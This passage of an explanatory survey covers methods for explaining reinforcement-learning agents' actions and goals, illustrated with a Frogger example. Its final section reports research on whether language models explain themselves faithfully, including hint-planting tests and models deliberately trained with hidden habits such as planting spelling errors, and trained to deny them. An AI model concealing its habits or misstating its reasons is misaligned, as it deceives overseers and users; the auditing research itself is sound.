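2. It finds the states to which the question applies, using a statistical model of the robot's behaviour.
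3. It looks for a combination of readable features, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covers most of these states.
4. It turns this combination into a sentence.

Suppose a frog hops north in 40 of the states it meets on the river, and 36 of them have a log or a lilypad to the north. The system could answer, "I hop north when there is a log or a lilypad to the north." This answer leaves out the other four states. If the frog does something else in two other states that fit the description, the answer is also wrong about those two. Adding conditions would correct these errors but make the answer longer.

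Hayes and Shah applied the system to several types of controller, including hand-written rules and deep reinforcement learning. They report in their abstract that it helps non-experts diagnose faults, but Amitai and colleagues note that the evidence consists of example cases and that a programmer has to annotate the robot's code.

PolicyExplainer, the tool by Mishra and colleagues, takes its descriptions from a decision tree. The tree learns from a list of states and the agent's action in each, and it matches at least 99% of the agent's choices. The tree only has to describe the states on that list, so it doesn't matter that fitting it this closely would normally make it unreliable in new cases.

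For a "why" question, the tool shows the conditions along the branch that leads to the current state. For a "when" question, it shows the three branches that cover the most states in which the agent takes the action. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar state in which the agent would have taken the other action and shows the conditions for both.

Mishra and colleagues give the example of a robot that can carry two boxes but always delivers one before fetching the other. A user asks why it moved east instead of picking up the second box. The answer is that the robot moves east when it is already holding a box and a box lies to the left of the goal. The user then asks when the robot picks up a box, and learns that it does so only when it is holding none.

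The user can now predict what the robot will do next time. But the rule doesn't explain why the robot avoids carrying two boxes, because the tree learned only which actions go with which states. The action values show that the agent estimates picking up the second box to be slightly worse, but not why.

### Comparing the expected consequences

A user who asks why an agent took one action instead of another probably wants to know what would have gone wrong with the alternative. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) proposed that the agent answer by predicting the likely consequences of its own policy and of the alternative, then reporting the difference.

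*Interactive Explanations* builds on this idea. When a user pauses the Mario game and asks "Why didn't you jump right?", the tool simulates the agent's action and the one the user suggested for two seconds of play. It adds up the reward from each source, such as making progress or killing an enemy, and translates the probability of a bad outcome into words. It calls the outcome "certain" if the probability is above 0.9, for example, and "probable" if it is between 0.55 and 0.75.

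The tool also searches for a change in the situation that would have made the bot follow the suggestion. In one example, the bot answers that jumping right would make no progress and would be worse in the long run, but that it would have jumped if there had been a pipe in a certain square. If the user asks only "why?", the tool simulates the other actions and compares the bot's choice with the second-best one.

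The result depends on what the agent does after the first move. Suppose the simulation puts the frog that avoids water on a log and then lets it follow its usual policy. The frog has hardly any experience of logs, so it may well drown, and the comparison will make jumping look like a bad idea. If the frog instead follows a policy that can cross the river, it may reach a lilypad. The second comparison is more useful because the user was probably asking about crossing the river, but it requires the agent to have a competent alternative policy.

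A short simulation can also miss the consequence that matters. If the frog's log takes five seconds to drift off the screen, the log will look safe in a two-second simulation.

### Splitting the action value by source of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, separate the gains and losses that an action value combines. The designer divides the reward into types, and the agent learns an action value for each type. The overall value is their sum:

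Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

To explain why it prefers one action to another, the agent subtracts the other action's value from the preferred action's value for each type. For example, the frog at the river's edge has values of 2,500 for jumping north and 2,300 for hopping east. The invented figures below divide each value into three types.

| Source of reward | Jump north | Hop east | Difference |
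|---|---|---|---|
| Lilypads | 3,130 | 2,800 | +330 |
| Drowning | −480 | −380 | −100 |
| Cars | −150 | −120 | −30 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,300 | +200 |

The frog jumps because it expects more reward from lilypads, although it also expects to lose more by drowning and to cars. (A frog that drowns has to cross the road again.)

With ten types of reward, such a table would be tedious to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 130, so the lilypads are enough on their own, with an advantage of 330. If the largest advantage were not enough, the procedure would add the next largest until the total outweighed the disadvantages.

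The explanation then lists just enough disadvantages to show that each of those advantages was necessary. The procedure adds up the selected advantages except the smallest, then finds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. With only one advantage, the sum is zero, so any disadvantage would do, and the procedure picks the largest. The answer no longer mentions the cars and becomes "Jumping offers more reward from lilypads, which outweighs the greater risk of drowning."

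A developer who saw such a table for the frog that avoids water would have a good chance of spotting the oversized penalty for drowning.

The separate values are useful only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how an earlier method can fail when it calculates each type of value as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that type. They tested it in a small grid with gold bars worth 10 points each and a treasure chest worth 15. Reaching the treasure ended the episode.

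The agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. It had calculated its treasure value as if it would take the treasure next, and its gold value as if it would go and collect the gold. It couldn't do both, but the sum of the two values was higher for walking into the wall than for taking the treasure.

In their own method, the agent first finds the next action with the highest total value, a⁺, and then shifts every separate value towards

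r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the immediate reward of type c. All the types now assume the same next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the separate values become correct for the best policy if the agent keeps them in a table and tries every action often enough.

The explanation then uses the same numbers that determine the agent's choice, which is a clear advantage over using a separate model such as a decision tree. But the numbers are the agent's estimates and can be wrong. The designer also has to choose types that people understand. The published examples show how reinforcement-learning experts could use the method to find faults, but they don't test whether it helps other people.

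### Following causes through a graph

Reward types show what an action is good for, but not how it produces the reward. According to Amitai and colleagues, Madumal and colleagues (2020) address this by explaining individual decisions with a graph of the agent's actions and their effects on the environment.

In a simple graph for Frogger, an arrow could lead from "jump north" to "standing on a log", another from there to "next to a lilypad", and a third to "lilypad reached". To explain a jump, the agent follows the arrows to the reward and says, "I jumped onto the log because I can reach the lilypad from there." If the user asks why it didn't hop east, the agent can compare the two paths and answer that hopping along the bank doesn't bring it closer to a log.

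Answers based on a causal graph resemble the way people talk about causes, but they will be wrong or incomplete if the graph is. If the graph has no arrow from "standing on a log" to "carried off the screen", the agent can't mention that danger, even if its action values take the danger into account.

### Searching for moments with ASQ-IT

All the methods so far give answers in words or numbers. ASQ-IT, which Amitai and colleagues introduced in 2023 and described more fully in 2025, instead shows users video clips of the agent. Users describe the kind of moment they want to see and draw their own conclusions from the clips.

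In early trials, people wrote their requests in their own words, but many were too vague for a computer to process. For example, one person asked to see the frog take time before jumping on a log. The finished tool therefore uses drop-down menus to let users choose how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between.

Before anyone asks a question, the tool runs the agent many times and records every frame. An expert defines a list of *predicates*, statements that are true or false in each frame, such as "lane 1" or "behind another car" for a car on a four-lane motorway. The tool labels each frame with the predicates that are true in it.

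It then translates the user's choices into a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for describing how things change over time. Suppose the user wants to see the car move from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car. The formula is:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane 4)

The symbol ∧ stands for "and", X for "from the next frame", and U for "until". The clip has to start with the car in lane 1 behind another car, and the car has to stay behind another one until it reaches lane 4. Other symbols stand for "at some point" and "always".

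To find matching clips, the tool turns the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads the labelled frames one at a time and marks the frame where a match ends. The tool then reads backwards from that frame to find where the clip begins. It reads the recording at most twice, so the search time grows only in proportion to the recording's length. In a test with ten queries, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average, and the whole process took less than two.

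ASQ-IT's menus allow 30,000 different queries for the motorway and almost 11 billion for Frogger. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their frog sometimes hopped down for no apparent reason. A user could ask ASQ-IT for clips in which the frog hops down although the road ahead is clear, and look for something the clips have in common.

The tool shows only clips that match the query, which may confuse users. One participant in a later study asked for clips ending in lane 1 to find out whether the car could get there. The researchers had to explain that the clips would never show the car failing to reach lane 1, because such a clip would not match the query. To find failures, a user has to leave the end of the clip unspecified or ask for a crash.

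### Two studies of ASQ-IT

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries with clips or written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions.

Participants did better than chance on all six questions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them. Roughly nine in ten errors came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on what happened between the start and the end. The results show that most people can learn to read the queries, but not that they can think of useful ones, because the researchers supplied all the options.

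The second study tested this more directly. Amitai and colleagues built a faulty car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one AI course had to find out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects a variety of important moments.

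Participants all watched the same two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used their tool to check their ideas. The researchers gave 3 points for naming only the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for anything else. Participants had to give a single trigger as their final answer, so nobody could score 2 on it.

| Tool | Average score before | Average score after | Named the exact trigger |
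|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users improved, and none did worse. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users started with the right trigger but gave it up for a broader, partly correct one. Several said they never saw the clips they needed. One needed to rule out an idea and said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help.

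The scores don't show as clear an advantage for ASQ-IT as Amitai and colleagues see. The HIGHLIGHTS group had better ideas before the check began, so it had less room to improve, and part of its drop comes from having to choose a single answer. The final averages are only half a point apart, and the study had 13 participants, with a researcher in the room.

How participants worked gives better support. In an easier task with four possible triggers, all eight ASQ-IT users tested triggers until they found the right one. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip and mostly chose the trigger they had seen most often.

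### Answers that correct a false belief

The best answer can depend on what the user believes about the task, as well as on the agent, the situation and the alternative. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) start from the idea that a plan may puzzle a user because it is the best plan in the agent's model of the task but not in the user's. In their approach, *model reconciliation*, the agent looks for a small set of corrections to the user's model after which the plan makes sense there too.

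Suppose a user wrongly believes that in Frogger, frogs can swim, the cars never speed up and a lilypad can hold two frogs. If the user asks why the frog is waiting on the bank, the agent has to correct only the first belief, by answering "I would drown." If the user asks why the frog passed a lilypad that already had a frog on it, the agent has to correct only the third. The agent doesn't need to give either answer to a user who already knows the rules.

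The difficulty is that the agent has to know, or guess, what the user believes. Krause and Vossen also distinguish false beliefs from two other sources of disagreement. The user may have misunderstood the agent, or may understand it but want to reach the goal in a different way. New facts about the task won't settle a disagreement about how to reach the goal.

Model reconciliation also treats the agent's model as correct. The frog that avoids water could explain that it stays on the grass because it would lose 10,000 points by drowning. The developer would recognise the penalty as a mistake, but a user who didn't know how the game should work might accept the answer.

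### Repairing an agent after questioning it

An explanation is especially useful if the user can act on it. In *Interactive Explanations*, users can edit the bot's answer to change its behaviour. The answer lists the features the bot considered, the action it chose and its short-term goal, and the user can replace any of these. For example, a user could tell the bot to kill an enemy by jumping right when the enemy is a certain distance away.

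The tool then creates a small practice environment that fits the description. The bot begins each attempt with the suggested action, then follows its old policy with some random actions, which become more frequent each time it fails. It receives a reward only for the suggested goal. Once the bot has reached the goal three times, the tool computes a new policy and applies it to all states with the same key features. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

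The 13 participants, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, had to get the bot through a level with three traps. In one trap, the bot ran into enemies whenever there were coins above it. Twelve participants succeeded, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Eight said they could make all the changes they wanted.

For comparison, the researchers trained eight new bots with different rewards, which took three to seven hours per bot. Two of these bots fixed none of the three faults, and the other six fixed two.

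Asking participants to repair a fault tests an explanation more strictly than asking them whether it was clear, but the study had no group that could edit the bot without asking it questions. Participants could try out each change within seconds, so they may have succeeded largely by trial and error. Repairs could also have side effects, since two changes with conflicting goals could affect the same states.

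### Satisfaction and understanding

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer with written answers from the method of Hayes and Shah. Ten graduate students in computer science used both tools to study a simulated taxi. They told the researchers when they thought they had understood each answer, then rated each tool on a scale from 1 to 7.

All ten students gave PolicyExplainer a 6 or 7 for how easy its answers were to understand, how much they increased trust and how little effort they took. The written answers scored significantly lower on all three, and several students gave up trying to understand them. Three HIV researchers who tried the tool on a simulated treatment task also found it easier to use than the written version.

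The study measured only whether the students felt they understood, since they never had to predict what the taxi would do or answer a question with a right answer. The comparison also does not show that pictures work better than words, because PolicyExplainer limited its answers to a few rules and provided several other charts, while the written version listed every condition that applied. Shorter texts might have done much better.

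In studies that measured both, users' satisfaction did not always match their performance. Most people in the study by Admoni and colleagues preferred a written summary to clips, but the summary did not make them significantly better at recognising the agent. ASQ-IT's users were more satisfied than the HIGHLIGHTS group and had somewhat higher final scores, but the groups were too small to tell whether satisfaction and scores were connected.

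Users' confidence can mislead in the same way. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users adjusted their confidence sensibly as they tested their ideas, but one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. In a better test, users would try to predict the agent's next action or find a fault, and one group would receive no explanation.

### Questions that users don't think to ask

Most of these studies made it easy for users to notice that something was wrong. The ASQ-IT participants knew the car had a fault and saw two videos of it, and the Mario players watched the bot die or get stuck. In everyday use, a robot may behave normally for weeks and then fail in a situation its owner has never seen or thought about.

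Users also need a vocabulary that covers their questions. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users suspected causes that had not come up in the earlier task, such as the car's speed, which the menus did not cover. Other participants wanted to see how the car would react to an emergency vehicle or an obstacle on the road. Amitai and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate free text into queries, but warn that this might work less well because the menus keep users within what the tool can process. A language model also wouldn't produce clips of an emergency vehicle if the recordings contained none.

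Krause and Vossen argue that an agent that waits for direct questions will miss many occasions when people need an explanation. A confused person may frown or hesitate without asking anything, and an agent in a care home may notice a danger that nobody else has seen. They list signals to look for but report no experiment.

Amitai and colleagues propose that users start with a HIGHLIGHTS summary to get a general impression, then use ASQ-IT to investigate anything odd. The summary would give them a starting point for their questions, provided that one of its clips shows the problem.

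## Answering questions about goals

An agent can explain why it hopped east by comparing its options in that situation. Explaining what it is trying to do is harder, because a reinforcement-learning agent has a reward signal during training and a policy afterwards, and neither necessarily contains a goal. Sequeira and Gervasio list the inability to identify current goals as one of the basic shortcomings of such agents.

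A question about an agent's goal is also ambiguous, because the user may be asking about the task the designer set, the preferences the agent learned in training, or the outcome it is heading for now. These differ for the frog that avoids water. Its designer wanted frogs to reach the lilypads, training gave it a strong preference for staying out of the river, and it may now be hopping along the bank until its moves run out. A developer fixing the frog needs to know about the learned preference, but the game's instructions describe only the task of reaching the lilypads.

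### Agents with explicit goals

Some agents do store their goals. In a *belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent*, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. The programmer arranges the goals in a tree, with broad goals at the top, subgoals below them and actions at the bottom.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) presents a method for answering questions using this tree. To explain an action, the method collects the goals above it, then adds the beliefs that made its branch possible, the conditions that ruled out other branches, and the agent's preferences between branches.

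In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Suppose the tree also lets it buy coffee in a shop. If a user asks why it fetched the card, the agent could answer that it wanted coffee, believed its card was available and preferred the kitchen to the shop. If the user asks what it is trying to do, it only needs to state its goal.

A user may also want to know what the robot will do next. The method in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gathers the conditions attached to the current intention and to the intentions above it, then finds the next action that will change one of those conditions. It reports that condition and the steps that lead to the change. A robot holding a cloth could say that the table is dirty and that it is about to carry the cloth over and wipe the table.

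Programmers and users need explanations in different wording. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the same log at three levels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Reader | How a robot's move to the kitchen might read |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmer | The agent selected plan 3 for the goal "clean(kitchen)" and triggered the action "move". |
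| Design | Designer | The agent believed the kitchen was dirty, adopted the goal of cleaning it and formed an intention to go there. |
| Domain | End user | The robot is on its way to clean the kitchen, as scheduled. |

A logger attached to each agent records events such as new beliefs, selected plans and failed actions. One set of rules combines lower-level events into events at the next level up. Another set links each event to its cause. At the implementation level, the cause is the closest goal belonging to the same intention. At the design level, the rules trace an action to a new intention, and that intention to a new goal.

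The prototype covers only the levels for programmers and designers. Yan and colleagues leave the end-user level for future work because it needs descriptions of what the system is supposed to do for people, which the log does not contain.

A BDI agent's answers have an important advantage because the stated goal is the one the program used to select the action. But someone has to write the goals and plans first. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) treats behaviour as a way of communicating intentions that needs an explanation only when the observer would otherwise misread it. An agent can estimate when this will happen by keeping a model of what the observer thinks the agent intends.

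### High-value states in place of goals

For agents without stated goals, Sequeira and Gervasio use local maxima, the states the agent values at least as highly as any that follow. They suggest these may indicate acquired preferences. To estimate which maximum the agent is heading for, they use the likely sequences from their analysis of its record and pick the possible end state with the highest product of path probability and value.

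Suppose a frog on a log has a 60% chance of reaching a position in front of the left lilypad, worth 5,900, and a 30% chance of reaching one in front of the right lilypad, worth 5,800. Multiplying each chance by its value gives 3,540 for the left and 1,740 for the right, so the answer is "I'm heading for the left lilypad."

Sequeira and Gervasio compare the parts of such a sequence to the way people explain intentional behaviour. The starting point corresponds to the origin of the behaviour, the probability to the agent's beliefs, and the end state to the reason for the behaviour. They did not test such sequences as explanations with people who asked about goals.

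A local maximum may also be brief. In the arcade game Asteroids, destroying an asteroid can produce a maximum, but new asteroids soon appear and the agent keeps playing. An answer that named the latest maximum as the agent's goal would miss the larger aim of surviving.

### Intention-aware policy graphs

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) lets an observer propose goals and then check whether the agent's behaviour fits them. The method needs only a record of states and actions, not the agent's rewards or values. It uses the record to build a policy graph that also includes the probability of each action.

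A *desire*, in this method, is an action in a region of states. For Frogger, the region could be "on a log, facing a lilypad" and the action "hop north". The *intention* in a state s is the probability that the agent will reach the region from there and take the action:

I(s) = Σ P(path) · P(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum includes all paths from s into the region, except those that fulfil the desire on the way. Loops can make the number of paths infinite, so the algorithm works backwards from the region and stops when further contributions become negligible.

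The next table shows an invented record of 100 attempts to cross the river, sorted into four states.

| State | Times observed | What happens next | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bank | 200 | Stays on the bank 50%, lands on a log 40%, drowns 10% | 0.54 |
| On a log, no lilypad ahead | 80 | Comes to face a lilypad 75%, loses a life 25% | 0.675 |
| On a log, facing a lilypad | 60 | Hops north 90%, loses a life 10% | 0.90 |
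| Life lost | 46 | The attempt ends | 0 |

When the frog faces a lilypad, it hops onto it nine times in ten, so the intention is 0.9. One step further back, the intention is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. On the bank, half of the moves leave the frog where it was and only delay the result. Of the moves that take it off the bank, 80% end on a log, so the intention on the bank is 0.8 × 0.675, or 0.54. This matches the 54 out of 100 attempts that succeeded.

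An answer based on a very low intention value would be misleading, so the observer sets a *commitment threshold*. The method attributes an intention to the agent only in states where the value reaches this threshold.

| Threshold | States with an attributed intention | Share of the record | Average chance of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bank and both log states | 88% | 64% |
| 0.6 | Both log states | 36% | 77% |
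| 0.8 | Facing a lilypad | 16% | 90% |

Raising the threshold makes the answers more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. At 0.8, the method gives no answer when a user asks what the frog on the bank is trying to do.

The method answers "what do you intend to do?" by listing the intentions that reach the threshold. It answers "how?" by repeatedly picking the next state with the highest intention and reporting the actions along the way. It answers "why did you do that?" by calculating whether the action raises the intention on average.

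A frog that jumps from the bank has an 80% chance of landing on a log, where its intention is 0.675. Its average intention after the jump is therefore 0.54, the same as before. When an action doesn't raise the average intention, the method treats it as a gamble and reports the chance of an improvement, here 80%.

A state's intention already averages over everything the agent does there, so an action can raise the intention only by being better than the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent always takes the same action in some state on its way to a goal, the average gain will be zero, however well the action serves the goal.

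### Tests in a kitchen game and on driving data

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make and deliver onion soup. They recorded 1,500 games for each graph and proposed three desires: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already has one, and delivering soup. In one state, an agent's intention to deliver soup was 0.82. Its plan was to collect the soup, move right, move down and hand it over.

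The method did best on an agent in a divided kitchen, where each agent could reach only some of the equipment. With a threshold of 0.5, it attributed an intention to this agent 77% of the time, and those intentions had a 91% chance of being fulfilled. In a cramped kitchen, it could explain the agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle the rest of the time.

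A low share may mean that the observer's list of desires is too short. The partner in the divided kitchen could not reach the pots or the delivery counter, so none of the three desires fitted it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding others, such as putting an onion on the counter between the two agents.

The 91% is an estimate from the graph, like the percentages in the frog example. It is accurate only if the description of each state includes everything that affects what happens next. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) proposes letting the graph play in place of the agent, a more independent check that also works for state machines.

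In the divided kitchen, this replacement lowered the score of the best-explained agent's team by about 20 points from 395. The average score of another agent's team fell from 108 points to zero. That agent had been trained to work with a model of a human player. The loss disappeared when the description included the partner's position. Yet the intention scores in this kitchen hardly differed between descriptions, so good intention scores do not guarantee that a graph has captured the behaviour.

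The method was more convincing as a way to find faults. The researchers plotted the intentions of the agent trained with the human model over a single game. The agent had no intentions for about 80 steps, while both pots contained soup and it waited for a plate that its partner did not pass. Later it stood beside the delivery counter holding soup but never delivered it. Someone had left an onion on the counter in front of it, a situation absent from the graph, and the agent kept trying to interact with the onion.

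Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded city drives of about 20 seconds each from the nuScenes dataset. They described each moment by 11 features, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was ahead. Their list of desires included safe behaviour, such as braking for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and unsafe behaviour, such as driving past a stop sign without braking. A high intention for an unsafe desire would alert an auditor to a problem the car's maker may not have mentioned.

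Montese and colleagues conclude that the graphs give interpretable and reliable explanations and can reveal weaknesses in driving data and models. But the data did not include traffic light colours, so the researchers assumed every light was red. A car that correctly drives through a green light therefore counts as failing to fulfil the desire to stop. The clips are also too short to show a destination, so the answers cover only immediate aims.

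### Separating effort from difficulty

An intention of 0.54 could mean that the frog often does something else or that the river is hard to cross. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) proposes distinguishing these cases by using *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire.

In the example, suppose that the frog facing a lilypad would always succeed if it always hopped north, and that its choices make no difference on the other logs. Its potential intention on the bank is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.6. Its actual intention of 0.54 is close to this, so most of the failures are due to the river. If another frog had an intention of 0.05 in the same place, its choices would be the main reason for its failures.

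*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard. For an agent that knows its environment perfectly, an outcome counts as intended only if the agent's policy maximises the probability of reaching it. The frog on the bank would fail this test, because its probability is 0.54 and the maximum is 0.6. Most learned agents make mistakes, so a threshold is more practical for answering everyday questions about them.

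An agent may also pursue several goals at once. Montese describes a self-driving car that is changing lanes and brakes when another car cuts in. A useful answer would be that the car meant to change lanes and stay safe, and prioritized safety once the two conflicted. Current methods generally assume a single goal or pick the most probable ones, and Montese's work on priorities is still in progress.

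### Outcomes the agent expected while it learned

People who watch an agent's behaviour can miss what it expected to happen. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) define an agent's intention as the future states that contributed to its action values. They prove that nobody can reliably recover these states from the learned values.

The proof uses two routes with the same total reward. Suppose a frog can reach the left or the right lilypad equally quickly, and discounting halves the reward of 5,000 at either one. The value of the frog's next move is 2,500 whether it expects to go left or right, so we cannot tell from that value which way it expects to go.

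Yau and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a second table, the *belief map*, alongside its action values. For each state and action, the map H contains the number of future visits the agent expects to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. After each step, the agent updates it in the same way as the action values:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

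Here 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state-action pair, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. If the frog expects to go left, its map shows 0.5 discounted visits to the final hop onto the left lilypad and none to the hop onto the right one. Multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives the action value, 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the values always agree if the agent stores both in tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action.

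In a simplified version of blackjack, belief maps helped show that a poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating the game from the same hand would not have revealed this, because a simulation shows what really happens rather than what the agent learned to expect.

In a taxi game, the maps first showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to one as the taxi approached its goal. Comparing the maps for the two best actions sometimes revealed two equally good routes. The researchers inspected the maps themselves and did not test whether the maps helped users.

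The agent has to learn the map during training, so the method cannot explain an agent trained without one. With neural networks, the map is only an approximation, and Yau and colleagues warn that it could misrepresent the agent's intention. They consider the method best suited to tasks whose features are few and easy to display.

A belief map shows what the agent expects, which can include outcomes it would rather avoid. For example, a frog that jumps may expect some risk of drowning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a way to distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from those it only expects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

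Suppose the frog jumps north instead of hopping east. If hopping east were also guaranteed to get the frog to the lilypad, it would be just as good as jumping north, so the frog intended to reach the lilypad. If hopping east were guaranteed to drown the frog, it would not be as good as jumping north, so drowning was only a risk. By the same test, the frog intended to land on the log as a step towards the lilypad.

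### The dispute over attributed goals

The main objection to goals attributed by an observer is that they may exist only in the observer's interpretation. People readily see intentions where there are none. Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes an experiment by Heider in which people watched a film of moving geometric shapes and attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to them.

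Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call the desires they attribute to agents hypotheses that come from a human tendency to anthropomorphise, and say that attributing intentions may not be strictly correct but is useful in practice. The observer also writes the list of possible answers. If "stay on the grass" is not on the list for the water-avoiding frog, the method will never give that answer.

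An attributed goal can be tested by how well it predicts what the agent achieves. If an observer says that a frog intends to reach a lilypad and has a 0.9 chance of doing so, the frog should succeed in about nine out of ten similar cases, including in games not used to build the graph. In the cramped kitchen, an agent that acted at random fulfilled its attributed intentions quite reliably, but the method attributed an intention to it less than 0.1% of the time. Attributed goals therefore have to explain a reasonable share of the agent's behaviour as well as predict success.

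Correct predictions under the usual conditions may still not show which goal is right. "Stay on the grass" and "avoid the river" predict the same moves for the water-avoiding frog as long as the river is there. An example in Miller's review suggests a stronger test, which is whether the agent finds another way to reach the goal when conditions change. If somebody put a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo would climb it or knock it down, whereas a wall would stop iron filings on their way to a magnet.

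A developer could apply this test by replacing the river with grass. If the frog then crossed to the lilypads, it had been avoiding the water. If it stayed near its old position, the developer would need another explanation, such as a habit that no longer depends on the river.

A goal may pass such tests without existing as a separate part of the agent. This matters little to a driver who wants to know whether a car will stop, but a developer who wants to change the goal has to find what produces it. The developer can edit a BDI agent's goal directly, whereas the frog's behaviour comes from hundreds of action values and the penalty that shaped them. Language-model agents can state a goal, but their statements need the same kind of testing.

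## Whether language-model agents describe themselves accurately

Language-model agents give fluent reasons for their behaviour, but these may be false. When a model summarised other agents for Admoni and colleagues, its account of their reasons could only be a guess. A model's account of itself may be better informed, since the behaviour is its own, but this has to be tested.

### How to test an explanation

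An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the behaviour. Reading the explanation is not enough to establish this, so researchers change something that could affect the behaviour. If the behaviour changes, they check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a common version of this test, which plants a hint in a multiple-choice question:

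1. The model answers the question without a hint. Suppose it picks A.
2. The researchers put the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" before the same question. They choose C at random from the options the model did not pick.
3. If the model does not switch to C, they discard the case. If it does, they take the hint to be the cause.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning the first one wrote before answering, and judges whether it names the hint.

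Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 120 of those. Its faithfulness score is 120 / 300, or 40%. The other 700 questions don't count because there was no influence to report.

The last step uses a judge because a keyword search can mislead. A model may work out the answer on its own and mention the professor only at the end, as a comparison. The third step can also mislead, because a model that was unsure to begin with might have switched answers even without the hint. Asking the original question several times would show how often that happens.

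Models differ in how often hints change their answers, which affects how many cases can be scored for faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On average, hints changed MiniMax-M2.5's answers 20.2% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B's 44.6% of the time. A model can therefore have a poor faithfulness score and still be hard to mislead. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

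### What training taught the model

Developers often *fine-tune* a trained model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. They may not know everything the model learned from those examples, so it would help if the model could describe what it learned.

According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned to show a particular tendency, such as making risky decisions, could describe that tendency when asked. But *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models often describe themselves unreliably. Someone who wants to hide a model's habit can also train the model to deny it.

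Shenoy and colleagues train models to describe what fine-tuning changed. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known habit, such as adding errors when a user asks for a spelling correction. They then train an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights that fits onto any of the copies. They attach it to many copies, ask each whether it has any unusual characteristics, and adjust the adapter until the copies describe their own habits. A second round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. A developer can then attach the adapter to a model whose habits nobody has listed.

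*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tuned weights as

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model and τᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made. The adapter has to learn to put τᵢ into words, including for changes it did not meet in its own training.

The earlier method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) did not meet that last requirement, since an adapter trained for one setting was essentially useless in another. Shenoy and colleagues did better by using more varied habits, the second round of training and, above all, larger models. With a simpler version of the adapter, a model with 0.6 billion weights described new habits correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a model with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

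The hardest test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning habits, such as excessive deference to the user, and were trained not to confess them. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the adapter, and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

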